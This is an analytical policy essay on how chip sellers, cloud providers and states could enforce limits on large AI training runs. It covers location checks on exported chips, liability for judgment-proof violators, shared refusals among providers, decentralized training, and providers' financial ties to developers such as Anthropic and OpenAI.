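A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor could respond to a server in Singapore within two or three milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it look closer without extracting its key and using it nearer the server. Rough accuracy is enough, because the seller only needs to know which country the chip is in.

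A smuggler can keep a chip off the internet, and the seller would then know only that it had stopped responding. Honest owners also turn machines off. If one chip in a hundred is offline for repairs at any time, 10,000 out of a million exported chips would not respond. The bill would require reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion or when there are signs of tampering, but it allows a reasonable time to check and repair the mechanism first. Otherwise, BIS would get far more reports than it could investigate.

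The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the report. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

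Foster's account is plausible, though it is secondhand and comes from a supporter of the bill. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. That tool serves owners who want to know where their chips are. It is harder to say whether a similar tool would work against an owner trying to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, and "untested" is a fair description of that use.

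The bill would also take effect slowly. It gives Commerce a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in an earlier version, and Rehman calculates that stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. Someone could then refuse service after the sale, which would remove the main difference between a seller and a compute provider. Foreign buyers would presumably object to machines that the US government could switch off.

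### The duties a seller can meet

Sellers are most reliable as gatekeepers before the machines ship. A server maker or chip designer can identify a direct buyer and its parent company, get the data center's address, and see proof that the site has enough power. It can also record every serial number and report large sales to the authority. These steps are as cheap and easy to inspect as a provider's identity checks, so it would be reasonable to hold a seller strictly liable for skipping one, whether or not the chips were later diverted.

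For large orders, a server maker can also install the machines at the named site and run them before handing them over. This would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, because the conspirators would have needed a working data center and then had to remove the servers from it. A chip designer seldom deals with the site directly, but it can refuse to supply server makers that skip this step.

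After delivery, a negligence standard fits better. The seller should test random samples where its contract and the host state allow, compare repair and update requests with its list of serial numbers, and report any mismatches. Nvidia says it gives no service or support to diverted systems, so it already has a reason to check those requests. If a seller has done all this and a buyer still smuggles the chips out, a fine would mostly punish the seller for bad luck. Location signals could justify a stricter reporting duty once someone has tested them against determined smugglers.

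None of this would have caught the forty-person company, which rented chips that never left their data center. Sellers can help an AI agreement by keeping chips with compute providers that have duties of their own, and out of buildings where nobody would count the operations the chips perform.

Sellers also need protection from their own executives. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board. But at Super Micro, one of the accused sat on the board, so the law should let a seller's compliance staff report a suspicious order to the authority without asking anyone in the company first.

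## Why the duties weigh most on small violators, and how they are avoided

Fines are a poor way to stop the forty-person company. A provider can do much better by refusing to serve it, but this works only if the company can't get its computing done another way, and there are several it can try.

### Fines that a small company can ignore

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave the standard account of why fines fail. A person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because nobody can take more than the person has. Shavell showed that such people take part in risky activities they should avoid, and may also take too little care when they do.

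Suppose some investors put $5 million into a shell company to carry out a forbidden training run, from which they expect to gain $20 million. They plan to move the gain out of the company before the authority can reach it. Even a $100 million fine would cost them only the $5 million, so they come out $15 million ahead even if the authority is certain to catch the company. The earlier calculation for the forty-person company was less bleak, because it assumed that discovery would wipe out the profit. For a fine to deter these investors, the company would need

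assets of at least (expected gain) / (probability of capture).

That is $20 million if the authority catches every violator, and $80 million if it catches one in four.

*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes wrongdoers who cannot pay from those who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had often treated as one. The difference matters because an authority can make up for a low chance of catching a violator by raising the fine, but only if the violator can pay it. A shell company may be both hard to find and unable to pay.

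Shavell considered several remedies. A state could require a minimum level of assets, but this would also exclude people who pose little risk. In his example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule that required $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could have paid the $100,000. Shavell again warned that such rules may keep out some parties with few assets in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). For AI, a rule strict enough to deter the investors would exclude many honest start-ups. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer of them, but insurers are unlikely to cover a deliberate violation, and the contract might be void if they did. Prison can deter people who have no money, but it is costly for the state.

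Another remedy is to extend liability to someone else. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control the wrongdoer's conduct. A hyperscaler has ample assets and can withhold the chips. Its refusal would deprive the investors of the entire $20 million gain, however little their company owns, whereas a fine could take at most a quarter of that from them.

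### Supervising providers instead of customers

There are also far fewer providers than customers to supervise. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of companies that rent out AI chips, tracked 209 of them. The five largest owners hold most of the world's AI compute, while up to 2,000 customers could rent 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If supervising one company cost $500,000 a year, the authority would spend $2.5 million on the five largest owners, about $105 million on all 209 providers, or $1 billion on the 2,000 customers. It would have to find the customers first, and a violator can form a new company within days. Providers are much easier to find because they have buildings and sales departments.

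Some smaller providers may be nearly as judgment-proof as the violators. Shavell's model suggests a negligence standard would work better for these providers than strict liability. Suppose a small AI cloud has $20 million in assets, and a violation would do $500 million of harm. Checks that cost $600,000 a year would cut the chance that it hosts a violation from 5% to 3%. They would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so they are well worth making.

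Under strict liability, the checks save the company only $400,000 a year, or 2% of its $20 million in assets, so it skips them. Under a negligence standard, the company owes nothing if it makes the checks, so they save it $1 million a year, or 5% of its assets, and it makes them.

A company with less than $12 million would skip the checks under either standard. Compulsory insurance could give providers that small a reason to run them. Shavell found that it leads to the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful its client is, but to no care if the insurer cannot. An insurer could inspect a provider's identity checks and usage records fairly easily, so insurance seems more promising for small providers than for the developers who rent from them.

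### Trying one provider after another

One provider's refusal means little if the violator can simply go to the next. If each provider independently turns away 60% of violators, the chance that a violator gets in somewhere after trying *n* providers is

1 − 0.6^*n*.

If each provider independently turns away 60% of violators, a violator has a 40% chance of being accepted when trying one provider, 78% with three and 92% with five. If the providers share their refusals and treat them as binding, the first answer is final and the chance stays at 40%. Without sharing, each provider would have to turn away about 90% of violators to keep the chance at 40% over five tries.

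The 92% figure may be too pessimistic, because providers that ask for the same documents will tend to catch the same violators. If a disguise that failed at one provider failed at all of them, a violator would gain nothing by trying five. But a violator can also learn from a refusal and give the next provider a more convincing story.

Sharing refusals works only if a provider can recognize a customer that another provider has refused. The violator can apply under another company name, so the shared records would need to include beneficial owners and payment details. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

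American antitrust law is another obstacle because it may restrict what competitors tell one another. Egan and Heim note that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted sharing information about cyber threats, and they recommend either similar guidance for compute or statutory protection. A statute seems safer for binding refusals, since competitors that jointly refuse a customer could look like a cartel organizing a boycott.

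Sharing also makes each provider's mistakes more harmful. Suppose each provider wrongly refuses 5% of honest customers. Today, an honest customer can go elsewhere and will almost certainly find a provider. If the first refusal were binding, 50 of every 1,000 honest customers would lose access everywhere. The states could instead make refusals binding only after two or three providers had turned the customer away:

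| Refusals needed to bind every provider | Violators who still get in | Honest customers shut out, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 50 |
| Two | 64% | 2 or 3 |
| Three | 78% | about 0.1 |
| No sharing, five tries | 92% | almost none |

If 1,000 honest customers and ten violators applied, the first rule would shut out 50 honest customers and six violators. The second would shut out only two or three honest customers, but just three or four violators.

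A better rule would suspend the application at every provider after the first refusal, until the authority had reviewed it. In this example, the authority would review 56 cases. If it decided nine in ten correctly, about 45 of the 50 honest customers would get their chips after a delay, and at least five of the six violators would stay out. Heim and colleagues similarly want any power to halt training to come with a process for appeal and corrective action. A refused customer would need to know the reason so that it could correct an error, such as confusion with another company, and the authority would need a short deadline. Only the authority should be able to make a refusal permanent, because a cloud company could otherwise use the system against a business rival.

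### Split orders, front companies and weaker providers

Cloud providers and chip vendors may never refuse a violator if each of its orders looks too small to matter. No developer is publicly known to have split up a forbidden training run this way, which is unsurprising because no agreement yet forbids one. The closest evidence is about access to finished models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million answers from its Claude models, which they could use to train their own models. On average, that is fewer than 700 answers per account. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

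Renting thousands of chips is harder than opening a Claude account, so a split training run would involve far fewer accounts. The case still shows how sharing information can help. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and other companies had seen some of the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic now shares technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and has tightened its checks on the types of account that fraudsters misused most.

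Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, think providers might detect a split run from how much data customers exchange with outside computers and where it goes. They expect this to be difficult unless providers share information, and judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. Heim and colleagues say providers should look at how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. A customer that moves a half-trained model from one provider to another may never reach the limit at either, but both can see that it is computing at an unusually high rate.

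The states could also make splitting a run a violation in itself. Egan and Heim note that American law does this for people who break up cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit. An authority that found the pieces of a run would then not have to prove that each piece was unlawful.

Front companies make split orders harder to connect. Egan and Heim expected that the American duty to report beneficial owners would help, but the duty no longer covers American companies. They also expected determined buyers to keep hiding their identities, so the authority may have to investigate the largest customers itself.

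The violator's other option is a provider that asks fewer questions. SemiAnalysis tracked 124 providers in October 2024 and 209 about a year later. Many of them probably could not supply 10,000 recent chips to one customer for four months, so fewer are real alternatives. Pushing violators toward less inquisitive providers also has some value, because an authority can send inspectors where violators are likely to go.

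Heim and colleagues suggest that a state could license compute providers, as many states license operators of critical infrastructure. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards against money laundering and asks its members to check customers from those countries more closely. They also discuss a "club" of states that would sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their providers. Some states might still use loose rules to attract AI companies, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinationals. The club would work only while its members led in making advanced chips.

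### Chips that no provider controls

A developer that buys its own chips has no cloud provider to refuse it. Companies other than the five largest owners hold 29% of AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Some of them use their chips themselves, as many buyers of smuggled chips probably do. Heim and colleagues propose a chip registry where companies would have to report each sale or transfer of an advanced chip. The authority could then look for owners with enough chips for a forbidden run, including those that don't use a cloud provider.

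A developer could also train one model at many sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several data centers, from decentralized training, in which many people contribute their own computers without a central coordinator. Large developers already practice the distributed kind. It makes little difference to gatekeepers as long as each site is a large data center with an operator that has duties of its own. Developers will probably build much larger single sites before they spread runs across a dozen of them, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

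Decentralized training could bypass compute providers entirely. *Agora* (2026) describes a network of 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips, that trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) in 40 days. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model more than eight times as large over the internet, with anyone allowed to contribute. That model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, although the comparison did not control for differences such as training data.

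These networks are still small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. With 500 billion tokens, the Agora run comes to about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. At the speed of that run, the same network would need more than 400 years to reach 10^26 operations.

But decentralized training runs are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models, but that their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. It concluded that they were unlikely to catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

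Decentralized training runs could reach the ban's threshold much sooner than they could match the leading models, because the threshold stays at 10^26 operations while the leading models keep growing. The largest decentralized runs in 2025 used up to about 6 × 10^23 operations. At 20-fold growth a year, they would reach 10^26 in the second half of 2027. That pace may be hard to sustain with volunteers alone. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak, a fifth of the threshold.

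If a volunteer network did reach the threshold, the authority would have no cloud company to fine and no single building to inspect. However, Kryś and colleagues found that no such network was fully decentralized in 2025. Most had a central server that combined the contributors' work or an organization that managed them. The law could give that organization the duties of a compute provider, including a duty to count operations, but this would stop working if the networks began to run without one.

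Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale data centers impossible to hide but warns that dispersed hardware could escape registration rules. Rahman recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could pay more attention to fast memory and the networking equipment that connects chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training methods keep improving.

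Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect compute to remain important. The new methods change where a developer can use its chips, but they do not reduce the number it needs.

### When a small amount of compute is enough

Better training methods reduce that number. In the earlier example, three years of progress cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 27. A customer could then train the same model in about nine months with 370 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. The world's AI compute could supply about 54,000 such customers, up from 2,000, which would put providers in a position closer to that of banks.

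A small violator may not need to train a model from scratch. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months. A company could download one and train it further with a small fraction of 10^26 operations, so a provider that counted the company's operations would find nothing unusual. Kryś and colleagues note that this later stage also suits scattered hardware particularly well.

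Heim and colleagues propose that regulators consider signs of risk besides compute, such as how many people use a model and how much it can do without supervision. Providers could help with this because running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers. So even if providers missed the training, they might be able to limit how widely a violator offers its model. This would do little to stop someone who needed only a few copies, for example to attack a computer network.

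### Leverage over small, mid-sized and large violators

Gatekeepers have the most leverage over small companies that rent computing power. A company of forty people probably cannot afford to buy 10,000 chips. If all the compute providers in the participating states refuse to serve it, it has to find a provider outside the agreement or settle for a much smaller training run. This leverage will shrink if a few hundred chips become enough to train the model it wants, because an order of that size attracts little attention.

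Gatekeepers have much less control over a mid-sized firm that owns its cluster. A chip vendor can refuse the original sale or the next one, and a landlord can cut off the power, but no cloud company is watching the work. Ordinary fines are more useful against such a firm because it has something to lose. If it owns $300 million worth of chips free of debt and expects to gain $100 million from a forbidden run, a fine that takes the chips will deter it as long as the chance of being caught is above one in three. The authority should therefore put more effort into registering and inspecting these firms' clusters than into making their suppliers liable.

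Large developers can pay very large fines, but some depend on providers as much as the small company does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both owned very little of this hardware. According to Epoch AI, both companies' computing power had been growing about fourfold a year or faster, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Few providers could replace that much capacity at short notice, so losing a provider would harm either company.

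OpenAI rents from several providers, and a forbidden run would not need all of them. OpenAI could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days with a tenth of its capacity. A provider would also hesitate to cut off a company that has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use chips that belong to their parent companies, so no outside cloud provider could refuse them.

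## Providers that own or fund the developers they would check

A gatekeeper is useful only if it can afford to lose the customer. A cloud provider that turns away the forty-person company gives up $150 million. Cutting off one of the largest developers could cost a provider a third of its revenue, or reduce the value of its investment in that developer by tens of billions of dollars. When a provider trains its own models, there is no separate customer to refuse.

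### Ties between providers and developers

If Google trained a new Gemini model on its own cloud without registering the run, it would be both the provider and the violator. Microsoft is partly in this position too. It said in its earnings call for the quarter to June 2026 that its Maia 200 chips ran both OpenAI's models and its own MAI models. SpaceX, which operates Colossus 2, was training its Grok 5 model there in May 2026 while renting capacity to Anthropic, according to a securities filing quoted in Willison (2026).

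Such a provider also competes with some of its customers, so it may apply the rules more strictly to them than to itself. Ramzanali cites a Federal Trade Commission finding that one hyperscaler gave a large AI partner priority over a start-up for scarce chips. Under an AI agreement, a provider could do the same and claim that it was complying with the rules.

Other providers own part of a developer. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2026). dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026 and still owed it $7.2 billion when the quarter ended. If Microsoft shut OpenAI down, it might struggle to collect that debt.

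Amazon has much more at stake as an investor in Anthropic than as a supplier. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Google's share of Anthropic after the November 2026 stock offering at 13.7% and Amazon's at 14.7%, or 23.8% if Amazon converts all its notes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, or roughly $11 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). But Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (2026) in the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon could easily afford to lose Anthropic as a customer, but a 10% fall in the value of that investment would cost it $24 billion.

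For smaller providers, the danger is relying on revenue from the developers they would check. One customer, which SpaceX calls "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of the company's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic, which now pays SpaceX more than the US government does.

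| Provider | Developer | Developer's payments as a share of the provider's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | 2.1% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 11% |
| Akamai | Anthropic | 39% |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | 63% |
| Nscale | Anthropic | about 2,300% |

The OpenAI figure is actual revenue for the quarter to September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the others by comparing Anthropic's yearly commitments with each provider's revenue. SpaceX's figure is higher than 34.5% because Anthropic's payments are still rising. Nscale's is above 100% because the contract it signed is far larger than its existing business.

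Providers can reduce this dependence. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud, had 85% of its order backlog with one customer at the start of 2025 and no more than 35% by that autumn, according to Alpha Spread. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that he felt better each time the company turned down some business, because he did not want all the demand to be for one kind of service (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*). Even so, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's order backlog that December, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

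Chip vendors have begun to finance their buyers. Alongside Anthropic's public offering, seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock. Nvidia and Google committed to $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners to the rest. These suppliers cover almost every stage of the supply chain, from foundry to cloud. For Nvidia, $10 billion is less than a tenth of one quarter's data-center revenue, so this stake alone should not stop it from refusing an order.

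Broadcom has more to lose, because a vendor that refuses to supply a company it has lent to also endangers its own loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash.

Nvidia's investments also weaken the idea that a vendor could discipline careless cloud companies by refusing to sell them chips. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the AI clouds it would have to discipline. It can also have an interest in a cloud's customers. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month for compute in a deal that puts Nvidia on both sides.

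### What it costs to refuse a dominant customer

Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Suppose an imaginary provider has a contract of that size with thirty months left, and discovers that its customer has begun an unregistered run. If it ends the contract, the chips stand idle for *m* months until it finds new customers, who pay a fraction *d* less. Ignoring savings on electricity, the provider loses

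3.1 × (*m* + *d* × (30 − *m*)) billion dollars.

If the authority would prove half of such violations, the fine has to be twice the lost revenue before refusing becomes the cheaper choice:

| What happens to the chips | Revenue lost by refusing | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented again after one month at the same price | $3.1 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Rented again after three months at the same price | $9.3 billion | $18.6 billion |
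| Rented again after three months for 20% less | $26 billion | $52 billion |
| Never rented again | $93 billion | $186 billion |

The fines considered so far are much too small. A fine of ten times the rent for the run would be $1.5 billion at the forty-person company's prices, so the provider's expected fine is $750 million, about a week's income from this customer. No authority could collect a fine of ten times the value of the remaining contract, which would be $930 billion, or about 16 years of SpaceX's revenue at its recent pace.

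A temporary ban on new large customers would be a stronger threat. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reports that SpaceX's latest hosting deal is worth about $13.3 billion a year. If a ban made our provider lose one such deal for a year, the expected loss would be about $6.7 billion. That loss would be a large enough threat if the provider can rent out the chips again within two months, but not if it needs three.

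How soon it can do so depends on the market. In June 2026 SpaceX told the US securities regulator that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was scarce. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it was arguing that it did not have to publish the contracts. But its later deals support the claim, and CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that the company's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune.

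A provider would still need almost three customers the size of SpaceX's latest one to replace $3.1 billion a month. The shortage may not last, either. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's warning that lenders have almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial income comes from AI data centers, and that few of the 200-plus small AI clouds will survive. Musk runs a competitor, but a small cloud with heavy debts would find it hard to give up its main customer.

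Even a very large fine may not deter a provider like Nscale from serving a customer whose contract is many times its current revenue. The provider may go bankrupt if it refuses the customer. It may also go bankrupt if the authority catches it serving the customer, but serving is still the better choice as long as it has some chance of escaping detection.

### What a close tie can add

The case for relying on tied providers is that they know more about the developer and have more influence over it. According to Ramzanali, the Federal Trade Commission found that the three hyperscalers' partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic involved information sharing and some rights of control. An investor that helps plan a developer's data centers may learn about a large training run months before it starts. This early notice could be more useful than any monitoring during the run if the site can perform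 10^26 operations in four days.

Anthropic's business partners have little voting power over the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they mainly hold nonvoting shares, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can choose most of the board.

Their commercial influence is greater. Anthropic got 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and a similar clause could require the developer to comply with an AI agreement. Replacing a provider at short notice is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5 billion of costly short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching donations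 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

However, an investor may not want to use this influence. An investor with a 15% stake bears 15% of the loss if the authority discovers a forbidden run and receives 15% of the gain if the authority does not, so a run that is a good bet for the developer is a good bet for the investor too. Its stake therefore gives the investor a reason to stop a forbidden run only if the run would probably lose money.

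Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other businesses and government contracts to protect, so they may be more cautious than the developer and could be good at preventing violations. They are less suited to reporting a violation that has already happened, because the report would reduce the value of their investment.

### Reports, auditors and compliance units

Heim and colleagues' proposal to apply the same duties to in-house computing would give the authority an operation count from companies that serve only themselves. But these companies would be reporting on themselves, and without outside customers there are no independent bills to compare with their figures. On a site with outside customers, the authority can check whether the figures add up. Suppose sellers' records show 500,000 H100-equivalents in a building, and customers' bills account for 325,000. The company has to explain the other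 175,000, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days. If it says they were idle, the authority should be able to confirm that from the electricity bill. If it says they did many small jobs, the authority has to look at the work itself.

Outside auditors with no stake in the work could examine it. But if the company chooses and pays them, they may become as reluctant to lose a client as Arthur Andersen was. The authority could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on large providers. Even then, a yearly audit would find a four-day run long after it had finished, so auditors would need continuous access to usage records. The authority would also have to find people who understood the records and did not hope to work for the company later.

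A separate compliance unit can act faster because it is already inside the provider. Ramzanali notes that the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google have their own chief executives and a fair amount of autonomy, so keeping their compliance staff apart from the AI labs seems practical. The law could let the unit pause a job without asking the sales department, and bar the parent company from dismissing the unit's head without the authority's consent. These rules would protect the staff from everyday pressure, but the parent would still set their budget and lose money whenever they stopped a profitable run.

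### Limits on ownership and dependence

Ramzanali recommends structural separation for cloud companies, mainly to improve competition. If the separation covered AI developers, a company could not both run a cloud and own a developer. This would remove the conflicts of interest that providers have when they invest in developers or supply their own, but a provider could then come to depend on one customer. If Google had to sell its AI lab, the lab would still need enormous amounts of compute and would probably become the biggest customer of Google's cloud.

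A state could also limit how much of a provider's revenue comes from one developer. With a limit of 10%, only a company with annual revenue above $372 billion could accept a contract worth $3.1 billion a month. Amazon and Alphabet qualify. Microsoft falls just short, since its latest quarterly revenue of $92.28 billion (Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026)) amounts to about $369 billion a year. The limit would push Anthropic away from SpaceX and toward Amazon and Alphabet, two of its largest investors. The state would therefore also need to limit providers' ownership of developers, but the two limits together might leave the largest developers with no provider to rent from.

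Requiring providers to disclose their stakes, loans and largest customers to the authority would be easier. Public filings are a poor substitute. Cape Fear Advisors compared 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet, for example, refers to Anthropic as "a private company". The authority could use the disclosures to decide which providers to inspect most often, though disclosure would not make a provider independent.

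### Regulating the developer directly

For the largest developers, direct regulation looks better than any of these fixes. These developers are few and easy to find, and they have enough assets for fines to matter. The authority could inspect their training plans and records itself, so the outcome would not depend on a provider acting against its own interests. But inspectors would need technical skill that governments often lack, and a developer could hide a training run from them.

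Providers would therefore keep two duties that require little independence. They would report each large customer's operation count to the authority and cut off access when the authority ordered it. A provider would not have to decide whether its best customer had violated the agreement. It would still lose revenue when it cut off a customer and might be slow to obey, but an authority can tell whether a provider has carried out an order much more easily than whether it looked hard enough for a violation.

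The law would also have to override the contract. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic can give notice to terminate one of their agreements before January 2027, or the other before March 2027, and both require 90 days' notice. In 90 days, 325,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations ten times.

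## When the provider answers to the state that breaks the agreement

A provider that cuts off customers on the authority's orders is useful only if the authority wants the customer stopped. Suppose the host state's defense ministry rents 100,000 H100s from a domestic cloud company for a month, trains a model past 10^26 operations and keeps the run off the national register. The cloud company can count the operations as easily as it could for the forty-person company, but the other parties to the agreement may never learn of the run.

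The case for gatekeepers rests on three premises:

1. Somebody with power over the provider is willing to punish it for serving a violator.
2. The provider is free to refuse the violator.
3. When the provider reports a violation, the report reaches someone who will act on it.

When the host state itself breaks the agreement, it employs the inspectors, makes the law that binds the provider and receives the provider's reports. Gatekeeper liability can then do almost nothing if the provider's owners, staff and buildings are all in that country. Other providers also answer to a foreign parent company or a foreign court, through which inspection, legal duties and reporting can still partly work.

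### Whether anyone will punish the provider

A state will rarely fine a company for following its orders, and it can cancel liability that already exists. After September 2001, American telephone companies helped the National Security Agency with surveillance that no court had approved, and customers sued them. In 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity for what they had already done, and the main lawsuits failed.

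The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' work toward national defense, similarly protects companies from liability for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order under the act. Unless the law carrying out an AI agreement overrode this protection, an American provider ordered under the act to host a forbidden run would not be liable for doing so.

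Even without a formal promise of immunity, a provider can guess how its own government will behave. Suppose the fine for knowingly serving a violator is ten times the customer's bill. Before costs, the provider still makes money on average if it thinks the chance of having to pay the fine is below 10%. If the customer is the government, the provider might put that chance close to zero.

Another state may be willing to punish the provider instead. The United States tried this with two state-controlled banks that handled Iran's money.

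In 2019, US prosecutors charged Halkbank, a bank owned by the Turkish state, with helping Iran evade sanctions. According to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey's Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026), they accused it of secretly transferring $20 billion in restricted funds, turning oil revenue into gold and cash, and creating records of fake food shipments to justify the transfers. Halkbank argued that state ownership made it immune from prosecution in another country's courts. A lower court let the case proceed, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court left that decision in place.

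The bank never stood trial. In March 2026 it reached an agreement with the Justice Department that involved no fine or admission of wrongdoing. It had to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran, and it hired Ernst & Young to review its compliance for 90 days. A judge dismissed the charges on June 17, after a prosecutor said that the agreement arose from diplomacy over a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, in which Turkey had been instrumental. According to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026), prosecutors had asked for dismissal "with prejudice", so they cannot bring the same charges again.

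American agents arrested one of the bank's executives, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, while he was visiting the United States in 2017, and a New York jury convicted him. OCCRP's *Sanctions Evader Zarrab Avoids Prison After Aiding U.S. Prosecutors* describes how the main witness against him, a gold trader, later escaped a prison sentence. So a foreign prosecution may still frighten managers who travel, even if their employer is too important to punish.

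The other bank, Bank of Kunlun, belongs to the financial arm of CNPC, a Chinese state oil company. In July 2012 the US Treasury punished it for serving sanctioned Iranian banks. OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012) gave American banks ten days to close any accounts they held for Kunlun. The Treasury took the same step that day against Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, which came off the sanctions list in less than ten months. Kunlun was still on it in December 2020, according to *OFAC Iran FAQ 207*.

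Kunlun could tolerate this because its main business did not require dollars. NDTV's *Mystery Bank In Beijing Behind China's Silence On The US-Iran Conflict?* explains that payments for Iranian oil went into yuan accounts at Kunlun, outside the American financial system.

American pressure had more effect in 2018. The Algemeiner's *China's Bank of Kunlun to Stop Receiving Iran Payments* (2018) reported that the bank had orally told clients it would stop taking Iranian payments in yuan that November. It resumed them in December. But it then told clients it would not process payments that breached US sanctions, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Policy Change at China's Bank of Kunlun Cuts Iran Sanctions Lifeline*.

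The pressure seems to have worked through the bank's owner, CNPC. People familiar with the matter told the Reuters reporter Chen that CNPC had come to see the Iranian business as a liability that got in the way of the bank's insurance and leasing services. Even then, Kunlun kept an account for Iran's central bank that received about $18 billion in payments from Chinese national oil companies.

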